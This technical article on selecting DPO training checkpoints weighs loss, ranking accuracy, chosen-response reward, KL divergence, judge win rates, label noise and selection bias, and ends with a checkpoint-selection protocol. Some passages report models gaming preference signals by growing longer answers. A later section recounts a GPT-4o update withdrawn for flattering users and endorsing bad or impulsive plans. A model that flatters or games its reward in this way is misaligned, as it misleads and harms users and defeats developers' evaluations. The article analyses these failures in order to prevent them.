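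Wills and colleagues point out that a model can rank a pair of responses correctly even when both have lost probability, so high accuracy does not show that the model writes better responses. Their theory also shows that if a model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible value by $\Delta$, its accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2\Delta}$ below the best possible. This constrains accuracy only loosely, since an excess loss of 0.02 allows a shortfall of 20 percentage points.

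Ranking accuracy, an older measure, is the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. It does not use the reference model. In the 2024 study of preference rankings, most preference-trained models scored below 60% on common datasets. Zephyr's DPO model ranked 42% of pairs correctly on one dataset, or 54% after a correction for length, although it was a good chat model for its time.

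Ranking accuracy depends heavily on the reference model. If the reference favours the rejected response by 20 nats, then at beta = 0.1 DPO must cut the loss on that pair from 0.693 to 0.127 before the ranking changes. In a five-epoch Pythia run, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the time held-out loss was lowest.

In the one-epoch run, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but later win rate fell while accuracy kept rising. The researchers suspect that pushing the margin too far damages writing ability the model acquired in pre-training. Rising accuracy is thus a reasonable sign of improvement early in a run, but it doesn't show when the writing has stopped improving.

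Margin is even less useful for choosing a checkpoint, since it usually keeps growing until the end of a run, whether or not the model has improved. *The Paradox of Preference* (Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar, 2024) measured training loss and MT-Bench score at four points in a DPO run on labels from GPT-4 Turbo. The loss fell from 0.212 to 0.018, which would mean the margin rose from 1.4 to 4.0 if every pair had the same margin. The MT-Bench score barely changed, at 6.81, 6.86, 6.81 and 6.99. In an IPO run on the same data, the loss fell from 11.8 to 3.2 while the MT-Bench score dropped from 6.58 to 5.13.

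### The chosen response's reward

In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) found a more useful signal in the same data. Tang trained a 9-billion-parameter model to handle customer-service tasks with software tools, and compared the model's own successful and failed attempts at the same task to find the point where their actions differed. The action from the successful attempt became the chosen response and the action from the failed attempt became the rejected one, which gave 161 preference pairs.

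Tang then tried 16 combinations of beta, learning rate and number of steps, and tested the resulting models on 375 tasks. The most useful guide to performance was the sign of the chosen response's implicit reward, which is positive if training has made that response more likely. Tang gives figures for three of the 16 runs.

| Beta | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen reward | Margin | Accuracy | Result |
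|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.000005 | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Highest average score |
| 0.20 | 0.000005 | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score fell to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 0.000008 | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe forgetting in airline and retail tasks |

Accuracy was nearly the same in all three runs and was highest in the worst one. The margin was smallest in the best run, so a developer who chose the largest margin would have picked the model with severe forgetting.

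A negative implicit reward on the chosen response can reveal a failure that loss and accuracy miss. In the contrived example of a model that came to write a poor response 97% of the time, the loss had improved, but the chosen response's reward was −0.23 because that response had become less likely than under the reference model. The reward would also be −0.23 if the lost probability had gone to an excellent response.

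This is why the sign of the reward can't be a general rule. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, win rate improved at first while the chosen responses became less likely, which must happen if those responses are typical of the reference model's output. A developer who insisted on a positive reward would have rejected some of the best models. Tang's chosen responses were not typical, because Tang selected them for succeeding where another attempt failed. A better agent could plausibly make such responses more likely.

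The study is also small. It covers one model, and Tang reports no error bars. Tang used the same tasks to build the training pairs, choose between runs and compute the final scores. The collapse in banking amounts to about five tasks, because the model had scored only 0.058 on those 97 tasks before DPO. Most of the comparison is between different settings rather than between checkpoints of one run. The closest to a checkpoint comparison is a pair of runs that differ only in whether they trained for 100 or 150 steps.

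### KL divergence and response length

A developer can estimate KL divergence from the model's own responses, without a judge. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, so a large value is a reason to examine a checkpoint more closely. KL divergence can't identify the best checkpoint alone, because the peak depended on model size and the training loss. It is more useful when a developer repeats a run with the same model and similar data. If win rate peaked at a KL divergence of 10 in the previous run, the developer can save extra checkpoints around that value in the next one.

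Response length is even easier to measure once the responses have been generated. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO models' responses grew longer throughout training, while their true win rate eventually stopped improving. Growing length with a flat win rate suggests that the model is exploiting a preference for long answers. But stable length does not guarantee quality, because over-optimisation persisted even with a length correction.

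### Judges, reward models and skill tests

Win rate under a judge is the most direct automatic measure because the judge assesses complete answers to new prompts. The judge can detect rambling, invented facts or failure to follow instructions, whatever caused them, but it will miss faults that it shares. If the judge also supplied the preference labels, as GPT-4 did for Zephyr, a rising win rate may only show that the trained model has learned the judge's preferences.

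A separate reward model is usually cheaper to run than a large language model as a judge. It also scores each response numerically, so it can detect a small improvement that would not change the winner of a comparison. But a reward model trained on the same preference pairs will probably reproduce their errors, and its scores may be unreliable for strange responses late in a run. The choice between the two can change the result considerably. In Cho and colleagues' comparison, a win rate of 77% under a reward model fell to 61% under a language-model judge.

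Tests of unrelated skills, such as mathematics, programming or factual questions, can reveal forgetting that a chat benchmark would miss. Many have fixed answers, so a developer can score them without a judge. The tests need to be broad because damage can appear in different areas, as reported for Tang's two bad runs. A developer who tested only banking tasks might have missed the worse run.

A benchmark can also be too insensitive to help identify the best checkpoint. Devanathan and colleagues flipped some of GPT-4 Turbo's labels before training and evaluated the models on MT-Bench. The model before DPO scored 6.75.

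| Labels flipped | DPO's MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.99 |
| 5% | 6.96 |
| 25% | 7.01 |
| 50% | 7.08 |
| 75% | 6.98 |

Flipping half the labels removes all information about which response is better, and flipping 75% makes most labels favour the response that GPT-4 Turbo had rejected, yet the scores hardly differ. Perhaps both responses in most pairs were better than the model's own answers, so moving towards either helped. A score that barely changes when labels are reversed is unlikely to distinguish two neighbouring checkpoints. Developers can check their own benchmark in the same way, by training one model on deliberately flipped labels and seeing whether its score drops.

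### Measuring win rate during a run

In their experiments, Barla and colleagues had a judge assess answers to 805 prompts after every epoch, which does not fit their claim that nobody can monitor win rate during training. For an 8-billion-parameter model, generating and judging the answers took about 30 minutes on one type of GPU and 1.25 hours on an older type. An epoch of ordinary DPO training took 3.61 hours on average.

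If the shorter evaluation time and the training time were measured on the same type of processor, pausing to evaluate after every epoch would lengthen the run by about 14%. Evaluating four times per epoch, which might be necessary to catch an early peak, would lengthen it by 55%. Using 200 prompts instead of 805 would cut evaluation time by three quarters, but the standard error of each win rate would rise from 1.8 to 3.5 points.

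*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes an automatic stopping rule for computing services that train many models at once. The service evaluates each model at regular intervals. If the score drops twice in a row, the service ends the run, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the processors to another customer.

In the main test, a reported 98% of the runs that the rule stopped were over-optimising. The rule caught 99% of all over-optimising runs and stopped 1.5% of the healthy reinforcement learning runs. A rule that stopped runs when the training loss levelled off caught 38% of the over-optimising runs and stopped 25% of the healthy ones.

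However, Zhang and colleagues simulated every run. They generated the score curves from formulas, added independent random noise at each evaluation, and tested whether the rule recognised the declines they had built in. Their simulated DPO runs improve and then level off but never decline, so the study provides no evidence about detecting over-optimisation in DPO. Zhang and colleagues say testing the rule on records of real training runs is the main validation still missing.

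The rule could raise many false alarms when a real DPO run levels off. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their measured scores differ only by independent noise. Any three successive scores have a one in six chance of being in falling order, and there is a 77% chance of this happening somewhere among the ten, so the rule would stop most of these runs early. That would do little harm if the model had finished improving, but it would miss later gains if the plateau were temporary. A safer rule would compare each score with the best so far and ignore drops smaller than the likely measurement error.

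The simulations illustrate why the spacing of evaluations matters. When Zhang and colleagues evaluated after every 5% of a run, the stopping rule saved 24% of the planned computation. When they evaluated after every 30%, it saved less than 1%, because most runs ended before the evaluations could show two drops.

### Wrong labels in the held-out pairs

Any measure based on held-out pairs inherits the errors in their labels. Let $A$ be the share of pairs that a checkpoint ranks correctly, and suppose that a random share $e$ of the labels are flipped. The developer will count a correct ranking as correct if the label is right, and a wrong ranking as correct if the label is flipped. The observed accuracy is therefore

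$$(1-e)A + e(1-A) = (1-2e)A + e.$$

When 25% of the labels are flipped, two checkpoints with true accuracies of 70% and 74% appear to have accuracies of 60% and 62%. The better checkpoint still scores higher on average, but its lead shrinks from 4 points to 2.

Suppose both checkpoints rank the same pairs and disagree on 10% of them. If the better one's true accuracy is 4 points higher, it must be right in disagreements that make up 7% of all pairs and wrong in those that make up the other 3%. With clean labels, about 250 pairs would make the lead twice its standard error. With 25% of labels flipped, the checkpoints still disagree on the same pairs, so the standard error for a given number of pairs stays about the same, but the measured lead is half as large. The developer therefore needs about 1,000 pairs.

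Random label errors mainly increase the amount of data needed to identify the better checkpoint, by a factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the flip rate. This factor is only 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, but 25 at 40%. The better checkpoint can still be identified with enough data as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

More data won't help if the errors have a common cause. Suppose the better response is the longer one in 60 of 100 held-out pairs, and annotators label all 60 correctly. In the other 40, the better response is shorter, and annotators wrongly choose the longer one in half of them.

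Suppose a validation set has 100 pairs, 80 labelled correctly and 20 wrongly. The first checkpoint has a true accuracy of 90% in both groups, so it agrees with 72 of the correct labels and 2 of the wrong ones, for an observed accuracy of 74%. The second checkpoint always prefers the longer response. Its true accuracy is only 60%, but it agrees with 60 of the correct labels and all 20 wrong ones, so its observed accuracy is 80% and it appears to be better. Adding more pairs with the same bias would only make the wrong choice look more certain.

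This failure is likely because developers usually take the training and held-out pairs from one dataset. Having several careful annotators relabel a few hundred held-out pairs may therefore be more useful than adding thousands of pairs with ordinary labels.

### Why the best score is usually too high

Even a perfect judge would leave some noise, because the prompts are only a sample. With 805 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is

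$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{805}} = 0.018,$$

or about 1.8 percentage points. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent. The highest of ten normally distributed scores lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the apparent winner will look about 2.7 points better than the rest. The gain is pure luck and will not carry over to new prompts.

Normally, though, all checkpoints answer the same prompts, so their errors are not independent. If a sample contains many prompts on which the model easily beats the baseline, every checkpoint's score will be too high, but this shared error does not affect their order. If the correlation between the errors is $\rho$, the average lead that comes from luck is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation of 0.75, it falls from 2.7 points to about 1.4. Neighbouring checkpoints often give similar answers, so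 high correlations are plausible.

Testing checkpoints on the same prompts also makes the developer more likely to pick the better one. If one checkpoint has a true lead of 2 points over another, the worse one would score higher 21% of the time with independent errors, but about 5% of the time with errors correlated at 0.75. The shared error remains in the winner's score, so the developer has to test the chosen checkpoint on prompts not used to choose it to learn how good it is.

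Selection may account for some published gains. Tang's best DPO run raised the average score from 0.338 to 0.355, or 1.7 points. Each figure averages three rounds of the same 375 tasks. If the repeats and the shared tasks reduced the random error to 1 point, the best of 16 equally good settings would still score about 1.8 points above their average by chance. Some of Tang's settings were clearly worse than others, so the effect of selection is probably smaller, but the improvement needs confirmation on new tasks.

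Barla and colleagues also used the same 805 prompts to choose each method's best epoch and to report its win rate, so the win rates are probably a little too high for every method. PEPO's lead of more than 4 points over χPO is less doubtful, because both methods' epochs were chosen this way.

Luck comes from the random seed as well as from repeated prompts. Two runs with the same settings but different seeds process the data in a different order and may peak at different steps, so a checkpoint that wins in one run may be ahead because of that order. In Chang and colleagues' supervised experiments, choosing by accuracy brought almost no average gain over keeping the last checkpoint, which is a reason not to trust a single run.

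### A released model that had passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The updated model praised bad ideas and reinforced users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

The following month, OpenAI published an account of what had gone wrong. The update had done well in automatic tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measured results were good. None of the release tests specifically measured flattery.

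OpenAI had trained the update with reinforcement learning, not DPO, and had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this and other changes had weakened the reward signal that previously limited flattery. The same mistake is possible when choosing a DPO checkpoint, because people often enjoy agreement and a model that flatters them can win preference tests. If user approval influences both the training and the final test, a high test score is weak evidence that the model hasn't learned to exploit that approval.

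The testers who noticed something odd had evidence that the averages didn't show. A win rate of 55% could mean that answers were slightly better everywhere, or that they were much more pleasing to most people but harmful to a few. Reading individual responses can distinguish the two.

### A protocol for choosing a checkpoint

No single signal is reliable enough to use alone, but a developer can combine them and guard against most of these errors.

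1. Decide the rules before training. Write down which checkpoints will compete, which measure will decide, and how large a lead over the last checkpoint is worth acting on. Save several checkpoints in the first half of the first epoch, because some DPO runs peak there, and then at regular intervals. Include the starting model and the last checkpoint.

2. Divide the evaluation prompts into a selection set and a test set. Keep closely related prompts together, and remove any that also appear in the training data. Don't look at results on the test set until the choice is final.

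3. Record held-out loss, accuracy, chosen reward, KL divergence and average response length at every checkpoint. Use them as warnings. If the chosen reward suddenly falls or responses become much longer, read some of the responses and consider testing more checkpoints around that step.

4. Have every checkpoint answer the selection prompts with the settings that users will get. Ask a judge to compare each answer with the last checkpoint's answer to the same prompt. Show the two answers in both orders, since judges can favour whichever comes first.

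5. Control for length. One simple way is to calculate the win rate again using only comparisons where the two answers differ in length by less than 10%. If an earlier checkpoint's lead disappears, it probably won because of length. This check discards many comparisons, so it needs a large selection set or a statistical correction that uses all of them.

6. Choose the checkpoint with the highest length-controlled win rate if its lead passes the threshold from the first step. Otherwise keep the last checkpoint.

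7. Compare the chosen checkpoint with the last one on the test set, using a second judge that neither labelled the training data nor took part in the selection. With 1,100 prompts the standard error is about 1.5 points, so a win rate of 53% would be two standard errors above an even result. Run tests of unrelated skills and of specific faults such as flattery, and have people read a sample of the answers, including some of the ones that the judge scored worst.

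8. Repeat the whole procedure with at least three random seeds. Report the average gain over the last checkpoint across all of them, counting a gain of zero wherever the rule kept the last checkpoint. If the gain appears with only one seed, keep the last checkpoint in future runs until there is better evidence for choosing another.
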